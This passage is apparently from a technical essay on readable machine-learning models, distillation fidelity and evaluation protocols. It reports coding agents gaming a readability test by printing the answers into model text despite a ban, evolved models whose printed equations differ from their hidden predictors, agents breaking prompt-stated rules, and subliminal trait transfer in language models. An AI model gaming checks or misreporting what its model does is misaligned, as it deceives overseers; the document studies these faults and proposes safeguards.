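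EAGGA starts with 100 candidates, using quick tests (including FAST, the pair-ranking method of Lou and colleagues) to estimate which features and interactions matter. It then repeatedly combines the feature groups of two good candidates, makes random changes, fits the resulting candidates and keeps the best. A random search over the same space did noticeably worse.

Schneider and colleagues show one complete front, for predicting days with high ozone from 72 measurements. The table gives some of its models, with shares converted to counts, and two models from outside the search:

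| Model | AUC | Features | Interacting pairs | Features not constrained to be monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | 0.802 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From the front | 0.841 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| From the front | 0.878 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| From the front | 0.895 | 32 | 0 | 25 |
| From the front | 0.906 | 31 | 378 | 31 |
| Sparse linear model | 0.894 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary XGBoost | 0.915 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |

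The model with five features looks like the best choice for someone who has to explain it. Its AUC is 0.037 below that of ordinary XGBoost, and the next model in the table needs 27 more features to recover less than half of that difference. A forecaster who only needs a warning might prefer XGBoost. The front shows how much AUC is lost with each step towards readability, but not whether the loss is acceptable for a given use. Small differences in AUC should carry little weight, because the test set had only about 845 days and a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. The linear model is also worth considering. No model in the published front dominates it, since every model there with a higher AUC has at least 22 features without a monotone constraint.

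On 20 classification tasks, EAGGA found a model that dominated a tuned XGBoost model in 40% of runs and a tuned additive model with pairwise interactions in 46%. The scoring made the additive model easier to dominate, because Schneider and colleagues counted all its features as used and non-monotone, regardless of the shape of its curves. Another model therefore needed only a higher AUC and no more interactions to dominate it.

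### Using an ensemble to speed up an exact search

When the readable model is a small decision tree, an exact solver can search for the best one. A common goal is to minimise the share of training examples the tree misclassifies plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf. The main obstacle is the number of places where a tree could cut a continuous feature, because the solver treats each possible cut as a separate yes/no question. In one Dutch dataset on reoffending, nine features produce 53,890 questions.

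McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, use an ensemble of boosted trees to guess which parts of the search the solver can skip. They make three guesses:

- **Thresholds.** They keep only the cuts that the ensemble uses. They then remove the least important cut and refit the ensemble, again and again, until its accuracy on the training data drops.
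- **Depth.** They limit the tree to a few levels, usually between two and five.
- **Bounds.** A solver normally has to prove that no better subtree exists before it can move on, which is slow. They have it assume that no subtree can make fewer mistakes on a set of cases than the ensemble makes, so it stops as soon as a subtree does equally well.

The tree still learns from the true labels, so the ensemble's mistakes do not become its targets.

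The guesses typically made two solvers 10 to 100 times faster. With a depth limit of five but no guessed thresholds, neither solver finished on any of the seven datasets within 30 minutes and 125 gigabytes of memory. With all three guesses, one solver took half a second to find a seven-leaf tree for the COMPAS data, which had a test accuracy of 68.9%. A nine-leaf tree took 35 seconds and reached 69.6%.

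A wrong guess can cost accuracy, and McTavish and colleagues prove limits on how much. For thresholds, let $H'$ be the number of leaves in the smallest tree that reproduces the reduced ensemble's predictions on the training data, and $H$ the number in the tree the solver returns. Then

$$\text{error of the tree}-\text{error of the ensemble}\;\le\;\lambda\,(H'-H).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.001, $H'$ is 40 and $H$ is 9, the tree's error can be at most 3.1 percentage points above the ensemble's. This bound is therefore loose when only a large tree could copy the ensemble. It does not apply if the depth limit excludes that large tree, and depth limits chosen for human readers often do.

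The bounds can worsen the result only where the ensemble is wrong and the best tree would have been right. If there are 50 such cases among 5,000 loans, the bounds can worsen the solver's total (errors plus leaf penalty) by at most 0.01. Both limits apply to the training data, and neither helps if the ensemble is poor, so McTavish and colleagues advise checking the ensemble's accuracy first. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) also addresses exact search over continuous features.

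### Counting parts

Both searches measure readability by counting leaves, features or interactions. These counts are easy to compute and hard to dispute, but they miss much of what affects readability. A feature's curve counts once whether it is a straight line or has 200 steps, and a feature with an obscure definition counts the same as age. Leaf counts cannot be used to compare a tree with an equation, and no count reflects how clearly a program displays the model. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a model with low counts can still be complex.

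### Asking people to predict the model

Asking people what a model will predict tests readability more directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that took this approach with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction for each apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price. The predictions were the same in all conditions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

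People predicted outputs best when they saw the weights of the two-feature model. They did worst when they saw the weights of the eight-feature model, worse even than people who saw no weights. Showing all of a model's weights can therefore make its outputs harder to predict.

Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, where following the model more closely would have helped, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model predicted far too high a price because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment they added a note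 pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared.

These experiments tested linear models on people with no special training, and a loan officer who uses the same model every day might do better. Such experiments are also far too slow for an automated search, which may produce hundreds of candidate models.

### Asking a language model

A language model can answer the same kind of question in seconds. Agentic-imodels, which Singh and colleagues released in May 2026, uses one to score readability during a search for models. A coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) writes model code rather than choosing from a list of known model types. It rewrites a Python class that fits a regression model, makes predictions and prints the fitted model as text. After each rewrite, the system computes two scores, records them in a file and prompts the agent to try another idea.

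The system ranks all the models by their error on each of 65 regression datasets, which are capped at 1,000 rows and 50 features. A model's prediction score is its average rank across the datasets.

The readability score comes from questions about models fitted to artificial data. For example, the data might follow $y=3x_0+2x_1$ plus noise, with a third feature that has no effect. The system fits the candidate to the data and gives GPT-4o only the fitted model's printed text. It then asks GPT-4o a question with a checkable answer, such as what the model predicts for $x_0=2$, which feature matters most, or what value of $x_0$ would produce a prediction of 8.5. Singh and colleagues wrote 200 questions, randomly selected 43 for the search, and used the other 157 as a check afterwards.

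Nine runs produced 467 working models. The table compares some of them with standard models. A prediction rank of 0 is best and 1 is worst. The last column shows the share of the 157 held-out questions that GPT-4o answered correctly.

| Model | What makes the predictions | Prediction rank | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | A tabular foundation model | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (evolved) | A sum of bent lines, plus boosted trees | 0.19 | 71% |
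| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (evolved) | Boosted trees | 0.36 | 80% |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit (evolved) | A short sum of simple terms | 0.48 | 76% |
| TinyDTDepth2 (evolved) | A tree with four leaves | 0.59 | 71% |
| Linear regression | A linear equation | 0.60–0.82 | 69% |

Among the standard models, those that predicted better were generally harder to read. HingeEBM appears to avoid this trade-off, since it predicts almost as well as TabPFN and is as readable as linear regression. The ranks don't show how large the differences in error are, and most of the 483 ranked models are evolved, many of them similar to each other. But the pattern held up reasonably well on 16 datasets that the search had not used, where the models' ranks had a correlation of 0.78 with their original ranks.

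The readability score depends more on which LLM answers the questions. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o, the new scores of 41 models correlated with the old ones at 0.83, but HingeEBM's score fell to 50%. GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. In a new search that used GPT-5.4 to answer the questions from the start, it got 73% of the 157 questions right for the best evolved model and 69% for linear regression, a difference of about six questions.

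The score also measures arithmetic ability. In the development questions, GPT-4o correctly named the most important feature 97% of the time, but correctly worked out a prediction from twelve active features only 24% of the time. A person with a calculator would find that calculation tedious but not hard. Singh and colleagues say they don't know how well the score reflects what people can read.

The system also checks some answers against the formula that generated the data instead of the fitted model's predictions. A model that fits badly can then fail a question even if its text describes it perfectly. Worse, a model whose printed equation is close to the true formula can pass even if it computes something else.

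### Gains in data analysis

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the evolved models help agents analyse data. They used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an expert's analysis. Four agents answered the questions, first with standard statistical tools and then with those tools plus a package of ten evolved models. GPT-4o compared the agents' reports with the expert analyses and scored the reports out of ten for correctness, completeness and clarity.

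| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

Most of the agents' improvement came from the evolved package itself rather than from the prompt drawing their attention to a package of readable models. When the researchers pointed the agents to two existing packages in the same words, the two Copilot agents' marks changed by less than 4% in either direction and Codex's rose by about 3%.

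The gain could come from the models or from the guide that explained how to use them. A single language model gave the marks, and it had also judged readability during the search. Singh and colleagues write that every agent improved on all 13 datasets, but their detailed results show one small fall, from 7.9 to 7.7, for Copilot with Sonnet on a dataset about Californian schools. The gain was smallest for the strongest agent, so newer agents may benefit less.

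### Models that print the answers

The instructions prohibited the coding agent from writing answers to the questions into the model's text, but some evolved models contained them anyway. These models scored well on the 43 questions used in the search and much worse on the other 157, and Singh and colleagues often found the answers when they read the printed text. The problem was most common in the run where Codex used its highest reasoning effort.

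The researchers caught these models with the held-out questions. Among the remaining models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65, but this is weaker evidence that those models are sound than it looks, because the researchers calculated it after removing the models whose held-out scores were far below their development scores. Removing the points that disagree most will raise almost any correlation. A better check would be to test for printed answers directly by changing the numbers in the questions and seeing whether the score drops.

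### Equations with another model underneath

A less obvious fault in some of the best results is that the printed model differs from the one that makes the predictions. HingeEBM fits a sum of bent lines. If this leaves enough variation unexplained, it fits boosted trees to the errors and adds their output to its predictions. But it prints only a short linear equation, which replaces each bent line with a straight one and leaves out the trees.

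Singh and colleagues give an example that shows how far the equation can be from the model. They generated data from

$$y=2x_0+0.5x_1+f(x_2),\qquad f(x_2)=\begin{cases}1.5\,x_2 & x_2>0\\ 0.3\,x_2 & x_2\le 0\end{cases}$$

plus noise, and HingeEBM printed

$$y=1.97x_0+0.52x_1+1.54x_2-0.12.$$

With $x_0=x_1=0$ and $x_2=2$, the true formula gives 3.0 and the printed equation gives 2.96. With $x_2=-2$, they give −0.6 and −3.2. The printed slope of 1.54 is the slope for positive values, applied to negative ones as well, though the researchers describe it as an average effect. They also report that the hidden trees capture the change in slope, so the model's actual prediction at −2 is presumably close to −0.6, and a reader who relied on the equation would be off by about 2.6. The printed text is also headed "Ridge Regression", a standard linear method that HingeEBM doesn't use.

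In effect, the hidden predictor is the printed equation's teacher. Neither score measures how closely the two agree on real data. The prediction score comes from the hidden predictor and the readability score mostly from the equation, so a model can score well on both by pairing an accurate predictor with simple but unrelated text. TeacherStudentRuleSpline, which has the highest readability score in the table, uses boosted trees to predict and prints a separate formula trained to imitate them.

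Of the ten evolved models that Singh and colleagues highlight, the five with the best prediction ranks all use a tree ensemble in some way. The best of the others is SparseSignedBasisPursuit, with a rank of 0.48. It still predicts better than linear regression and scores higher on the questions, which is a useful result, but it predicts much worse than TabPFN.

A printed equation can still be useful for describing the data. On a mortgage dataset, HingeEBM's equation showed the agents that gender had a small effect, and their marks rose. But if a bank used HingeEBM to decide on loans and explained a refusal with that equation, the applicant might get the wrong reason.

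### Readable code and unreadable models

Language models can also write the whole pipeline, from data preparation to the final predictor. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026) describes LACE, a method that searches for such pipelines. LACE keeps the four best programs, has a language model write twelve variations on them, tests these and repeats, up to 100 programs per run. It scores programs only on predictive performance.

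On 68 classification tasks, LACE with GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as AutoGluon, a leading AutoML system, winning on 33 tasks and losing on 35. It beat two other AutoML systems and an untuned XGBoost model. Two recent tabular foundation models were more accurate by a median of about 0.3 percentage points on the tasks they could handle.

Kitharidis and colleagues emphasise that LACE returns ordinary Python code that people can read, edit and reuse. In one of their examples, the program adds 60% of one model's probabilities to 40% of a random forest's, and an engineer can see and change both numbers. But the code only describes how to fit the model. A line that fits a forest is easy to read, while the resulting forest may contain hundreds of trees and thousands of tests, none of which appear in the code. The bank could learn from the program that its system uses a forest, but not why a particular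 applicant was refused.

Most of LACE's programs are of this kind. Of 1,020 final programs, 73% combined at least two models, 69% used gradient boosting and 53% used forests. The search pushed programs in this direction. Linear models appeared in 63% of all working candidates but only 56% of the final programs, while the share with gradient boosting rose from 60% to 69%. The search did not score the readability of the fitted model, so simple models gained no advantage from being easier to read.

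Editable code lets an auditor check whether a pipeline uses a forbidden feature or mixes test data into training. Kitharidis and colleagues checked all the final programs this way. They had stated the rules only in the prompt, and 22 programs broke them, for instance by combining four models when the limit was three. In a small experiment, the language model never used an installed copy of TabPFN until the prompt mentioned it, and usually did afterward. An analyst who wants readable models could therefore list only readable types in the prompt, but should also have a program reject any other type.

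LACE is better than Agentic-imodels at withholding information about the dataset from its language model. The model receives only the type of task, the approximate number of rows and the number of features of each kind, without the dataset's name, the features' names or the test data. This makes it harder for the model to identify a public dataset from its training and reuse what works on it.

### A search protocol

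The following procedure combines LACE's secrecy with checks against both faults in the evolved models:

1. Before the search starts, set aside some datasets and some types of question for the final test. Store them where the agent cannot read them.
2. Describe each task to the agent in general terms, without names. Return only scores and error messages, and never the questions or their answers.
3. Generate new data and new numbers for the questions each time a candidate is scored, so that there is no fixed answer to print.
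4. Take the correct answers from the fitted model's own predictions. Use the same function that produces the prediction score, so that a candidate can't use one model for the questions and another for the datasets.
5. Have a separate program calculate predictions from the printed text alone, and use their error as the prediction score. A hidden predictor then gains nothing. If the bank wants to keep a hidden predictor anyway, it should measure the text's fidelity to it on real applicants and report that next to the readability score.
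6. Enforce every rule in code, including limits on the length of the printed text and on the types of model allowed.
7. Run the same tests on simple baselines, including a sparse linear model, an additive model and a small tree from an exact solver.
8. Decide how to choose from the front before seeing it, for example by taking the most readable model within one percentage point of the best accuracy. Make the choice, then use the hidden datasets and questions once.
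9. Ask some of the people who will use the model to predict its outputs, and include a few cases where it is badly wrong to see whether they notice.

The single use in step 8 matters because a long search finds models that scored well by luck as well as good ones. Suppose each of 100 candidates is right on 85% of loans in the long run, and the bank tests each on 1,000 loans. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If the candidates' errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be nearly 88%. Candidates tested on the same loans tend to make similar mistakes, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but measuring it requires data that played no part in the search.

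## What a student keeps of its teacher

A student that is as accurate as its teacher can still treat individual applicants differently, and a student that makes the same decisions can make them for different reasons. An analyst might want a student to keep any of these properties, listed roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. **Accuracy:** it is right as often as the teacher.
2. **Decisions:** it gives each applicant the same answer.
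3. **Probabilities:** it is as confident in each answer.
4. **Mistakes:** it is wrong about the same applicants.
5. **Subgroups:** it treats each group, such as the self-employed, the same way.
6. **Features:** it relies on the same facts about applicants.
7. **Internal steps:** it calculates its answers in the same way.

If two models give identical probabilities for a set of applicants, they also have the same accuracy, decisions, mistakes and treatment of subgroups on that set. Real students only approximate their teacher, and they can match it closely on one property but differ greatly on another. Even if the outputs match perfectly, the features and internal steps can differ.

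### Accuracy and decisions

Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal decisions, because two models can be wrong about different people. Agreement on decisions does limit the difference in accuracy. Where the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only disagreements can separate their accuracies. Let $d$ be the share of applicants on which they disagree, $u$ the share on which only the student is right, and $v$ the share on which only the teacher is right. Then

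$$a_S-a_T=u-v\quad\text{and}\quad u+v\le d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |a_S-a_T|\le d.$$

Suppose the teacher is right 90% of the time and the student agrees with it on 95% of applicants. The student's accuracy could then be anywhere from 85%, if the teacher is right in every disagreement, to 95%, if the student is. Even if both are 90% accurate, they decide differently on one applicant in twenty.

### Probabilities

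If the teacher gives an applicant a 0.55 probability of repaying and the student gives 0.99, both predict repayment. But a bank that automatically approves applicants above 0.9 would approve this person automatically only after switching to the student. The two models can also give almost the same probability, such as 0.51 and 0.49, and make opposite predictions.

The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence, averaged over inputs:

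$$\text{KL}=\sum_j p_T(j)\,\log\frac{p_T(j)}{p_S(j)}$$

Here $p_T(j)$ and $p_S(j)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to outcome $j$. The divergence is 1.39 for the pair that agrees on the decision and 0.0008 for the pair that disagrees, so an analyst needs to report both measures.

### Why networks fail to copy their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested how closely networks match their teachers when they learn only from the teachers' probabilities (*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*). Accurate models often agree anyway, so the researchers also trained a control student in the same way from a different teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher.

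With a small network and handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images, as expected. A larger network, trained on photographs in 100 classes, was then distilled into a student with the same architecture. The student could have matched its teacher perfectly by learning the same weights, but agreement stayed below 80% even when many artificial images were added to the query set. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the best student reached 86%. The control students often agreed with the ensemble nearly as well, so a large part of the agreement came from both models being good at the task.

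Stanton and colleagues tested several possible causes. Larger students hardly did better. Results were similar with other architectures, a larger image collection and a set of film reviews. Querying the teacher on images it had not trained on helped only slightly.

Students disagreed with their teachers mainly because training failed to find a matching student. They disagreed even on the images used for distillation. In one test with a smaller network, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement came close to 100% only when the student started from a mixture containing enough of the teacher's final weights (37.5% was enough, but 25% was not). Starting from the teacher's initial random weights made no difference.

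These results come from networks trained by gradient descent. A six-leaf tree is more likely to disagree with its teacher because it is too small.

Closer agreement did not always make the students more accurate, and later results are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement never reached 100%, but on small datasets the students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relationship between agreement and performance. Agreement was more consistently linked to calibration in the experiments of Stanton and colleagues, where the student that agreed most with an ensemble was always the best calibrated.

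### Mistakes and subgroups

Even if a student agrees with its teacher on most cases, it may not make many of the same mistakes, because the teacher's mistakes are usually a small share of cases. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of applicants and the student disagrees with it on 5%, the student may have corrected half of the mistakes. If the teacher is wrong on only 5%, the student may have corrected all of them.

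Students seem to inherit some of their teachers' weaknesses. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) altered images to fool a teacher, then showed them to other networks. The images fooled distilled students 48% to 52% of the time and an independently trained network 44.2% of the time. Images designed to fool an unrelated network did not produce this difference, so the students had inherited some weaknesses specific to their teacher, though the effect was small.

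A student that rarely disagrees with its teacher overall can still disagree often within a small group. If the models disagree on a share $d$ of all applicants, and a group makes up a share $g$ of applicants, they can disagree on up to $d/g$ of that group. With 5% disagreement overall and a group of 10%, the student could reverse the decision for half of the group. If the teacher approves 60% of the group, the student might approve only 10%. Checking that both models are equally accurate within the group could miss this change, because the student could replace wrong approvals with an equal number of wrong refusals.

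### Features

Suppose that every past applicant's annual salary was exactly twelve times the monthly pay that reached their account. The teacher uses only the salary and the student uses only the monthly pay:

$$\text{teacher's log-odds}=\frac{\text{salary}-24{,}000}{5{,}000}\qquad\qquad\text{student's log-odds}=\frac{12\times\text{monthly pay}-24{,}000}{5{,}000}$$

For each past applicant, the teacher and student give the same probability of repayment, so all the properties that depend on outputs match perfectly. Then someone on unpaid leave applies, with a salary of 36,000 and monthly pay of zero. The teacher gives this applicant a 92% probability of repayment, and the student gives less than 1%. Additional ordinary applicants could not have revealed the difference, because their outputs are the same however the weight is divided between salary and monthly pay.

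The correlation does not have to be perfect. Suppose two features have a joint bell-shaped distribution with correlation $\rho$. If the teacher approves applicants who are above average on one feature and the student approves those who are above average on the other, they agree on a share

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

of applicants. This is 86% for a correlation of 0.9 and 95.5% for 0.99. A student with 95% fidelity may therefore ignore the only feature its teacher uses.

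In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026), the query images contained an artificial clue that was correlated with the right answer. Students trained by simple distillation did almost no better than chance on test images, while a more elaborate method, SubDistill, still performed well. Because the clues were artificial, the study does not show how often simple distillation fails this way with natural data.

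### Separating the teacher's habits from patterns in the world

If a student gives older applicants lower scores, the teacher may be biased against them, or older applicants may default more often. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) separates these possibilities by training two additive models on the same people and features. The *mimic model* learns to predict the teacher's scores, and the *outcome model* learns to predict the actual outcomes. Subtracting one model's curve for age from the other's shows where the teacher assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support.

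The method needs only a table of features, scores and outcomes, so it works for a proprietary model that outsiders cannot query. Before fitting the mimic model, Tan and colleagues rescale the scores, if necessary, so that they rise linearly with the log-odds of the outcome. They also calculate a confidence interval for each difference between the curves.

"Distill-and-Compare" first tests the method on two scores whose inputs are known. One is a simple formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave zero to the other features. The second is a Chicago police score that uses eight of the 16 features in the public data. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which include race and sex, but the outcome model used them.

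Tan and colleagues then applied it to COMPAS. The two models agreed closely on the effect of prior offences, but the mimic model assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white people, than the outcomes supported. It also assigned too much risk to women and too little to men. They caution that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

The COMPAS mimic model reproduced the scores only roughly, with a typical error of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A random forest did no better. One possible reason is that the data lacked features that COMPAS uses. Tan and colleagues tested this by checking whether the mimic and outcome models made large errors on the same people, as they should if both lack the same useful feature. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three audited scores.

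This weakens the finding about race. If COMPAS uses a feature that is missing from the available data and correlated with race, the mimic model will attribute some of that feature's effect to race, just as the student in the salary example used monthly pay. The results show that COMPAS scores differ by race among people who look alike in the available data, but not that COMPAS uses race.

### Internal steps

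Two programs can use the same features and give the same answers but still work differently. One might calculate the total cost of a loan by simulating each monthly payment, while another uses a single formula. The difference matters when someone changes the programs. An engineer can add a payment holiday in month seven by editing one step of the simulation, but the formula has no separate step for that month.

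Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the circuits that GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2 use to continue a sequence of numbers. The teacher has twelve layers and the student has six. One teacher head, which tracks repeated items, had no counterpart in the student, and a single MLP in the student did the work of two in the teacher. The student also relied more heavily on individual heads. The table shows how far each model's preference for the right answer (the log-odds against a wrong one) fell when Haskins and Adams disabled a head:

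| Role of the head | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moving them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the number to increase | 35% | 78% |

Similar changes appeared in two other pairs of models. A student like this may be less robust than its teacher, although disabling its heads isn't the same as testing it on unusual text.

They also propose a score for how similarly two models work inside, and argue that a small performance gap is little evidence of such similarity. On the number task, BERT and its student had a smaller performance gap than GPT-2 and its student, but a lower similarity score (0.89 versus 0.95). This example is weak because BERT could barely do the task and its student slightly favored the wrong answer. The scores also need a baseline: GPT-2 scored 0.77 against DistilBERT, which is not its student and has a different design,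 so even 0.89 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks.

An analyst who wants to preserve internal steps can train for them directly, as with the bridges between sparse and dense models. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) matches parts of the student to parts of the teacher and trains them to behave alike. It reports better performance than training on outputs alone.

### Subliminal learning

Students can also acquire traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called *subliminal learning* in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

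1. Tell a teacher that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. Train a student on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues explain this by the weights that the teacher and student share at the start. In a simplified version of the argument, both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, using squared error, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the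 teacher's is

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. The argument does not show which traits will transfer, and it fails if the models start with different weights or the teacher has changed a lot. This may be why starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights did not help in Stanton and colleagues' experiments, where the teachers had been fully trained.

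Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026) trace the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activity in this direction, and the student learns nearly the same shift from the numbers the teacher generates. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost nothing transferred. They argue that transfer between different models fails because each model represents concepts differently.

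Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student with the same base model got better at counting letters by training on those answers. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared initial weights are not strictly necessary. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every control student:

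| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are increases in the probability of naming the animal. Transfer between different models does occur, but it is usually much weaker, and in the strongest cases the student had often been trained so much that its general language ability had declined.

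When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, sharing a model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities cover every word, including animal names, so part of the signal was explicit. Removing animal names from the training loss greatly reduced the transfer.

The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, wolves appeared in 50% of a student's answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% without a system prompt. They found no effect when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, but Tang and colleagues found one when training all the weights of a smaller model.

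### Suppressed abilities

Distillation can also fail to pass on some of a model's abilities. *Unlearning* methods train a model to stop showing an ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, but a little further training usually brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated why, using a small language model that had learned English and Korean and a small teacher model that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the teacher's outputs on text in both languages until their outputs nearly matched. They also trained a new network with random weights to copy the same teacher.

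Both students now behaved like a model that had never seen Korean. When Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual student quickly relearned the language, while the new network learned about as slowly as the teacher. Two models can therefore give almost identical probabilities and still differ in what they can easily learn.

The same idea works even when the teacher once had the ability. Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress an ability, then distilled the result into a new network. The new network kept most of the wanted behaviour and was much slower to relearn the suppressed ability. Another version needs less compute because it partly randomises the old weights instead of starting afresh. They tried this version on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with questions related to biological and cyber weapons. It made relearning harder but lowered the score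 on a general knowledge test by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off.

### Students of a different type

Neither finding applies directly when a bank distils a network into a decision tree. The tree shares no weights with the network, so the argument from shared initial weights does not apply. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different architectures, but all their models were language models with similar designs, pretrained on large amounts of text. A new tree has no previously learned concept, such as that of a cat, that training on lists of numbers could strengthen.

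The tree can still copy an unwanted pattern that affects the network's outputs on the query set, such as a penalty for having recently moved house. This is ordinary imitation, and the analyst can look for the pattern in the tests at the tree's nodes.

Lee and colleagues' result probably extends to trees, although they tested only networks. A tree grown from scratch learns only from its training data, so it cannot acquire an ability that never affects the network's outputs on the query set. This is an advantage if the tree replaces the network, but if the network stays in use, examining the tree will not reveal abilities that further training could bring back in the network.

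## Testing agreement on samples

A tree has no internal parts that an analyst could match to those of a network, so she has to compare the two models' outputs. She can't try every possible applicant. Instead, she runs both models on a sample and works out what it allows her to claim about everyone else:

1. Write down which inputs the claim covers, such as everyone who applies through the bank's website this year.
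2. Draw queries from those inputs that played no part in building or choosing the student.
3. Compare the student's fidelity with that of a trivial student that always gives the teacher's most common answer.
4. Give an interval for the fidelity as well as a single figure.
5. Repeat the measurement within each subgroup that matters.
6. Search for disagreements on purpose, and report them separately.

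*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines fidelity as measured on a stated "use set", so the first step is part of the definition. An archive of past loans would be a poor use set for a claim about applicants, because it leaves out everyone the bank refused.

The queries must be fresh because an analyst who looks at the disagreements, repairs the tree and tests it again on the same queries will probably overestimate the agreement. They should also be independent. If 1,000 queries come from 200 customers who each applied five times, they may provide little more information than 200 independent queries.

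### The trivial student

If the teacher refuses 92% of applicants, the trivial student refuses everyone and has a fidelity of 92%. If the bank's tree has a fidelity of 95%, the share of the remaining gap that it closes is

$$\frac{0.95-0.92}{1-0.92}=37.5\%.$$

The disagreements may also fall mostly among the applicants the teacher approves, or mostly among those it refuses. Suppose the teacher approves 80 of 1,000 applicants, and the tree disagrees with it about 50. If the teacher approves all 50, the tree reproduces only 30 of the 80 approvals. The analyst should therefore report fidelity separately for the teacher's approvals and refusals.

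For models that output numbers, the trivial student always predicts the teacher's average. The common measure $R^2$ already includes this comparison, since it is 0 for that student and 1 for a perfect match. But a student with a high $R^2$ against the teacher can still be a poor replacement for it. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found linear students that closely matched a network but predicted the true outcomes worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

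### Intervals, subgroups and deliberate searches

If two models disagree on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent queries reveal no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. For 1,000 queries, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. If the models agree on all 1,000 queries, the 95% upper confidence bound on their disagreement rate is therefore about 0.3%, or 3,000 applicants in a million. This bound does not apply to applicants drawn differently, such as those who come through a new broker.

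If the sample does contain disagreements, the uncertainty in fidelity can be large compared with the gap between the trivial student and perfect fidelity. With 50 disagreements in 1,000 queries, the 95% interval for fidelity runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%, so the tree in the example closes between 21% and 54% of that gap.

A general sample usually contains too few members of a small group. If 3% of applicants are self-employed, 1,000 queries include about 30 of them, and 30 agreements out of 30 still allow a disagreement rate of up to 9.5%. To bring that limit below 1%, the analyst needs about 300 self-employed applicants with no disagreements, so she should sample this group separately.

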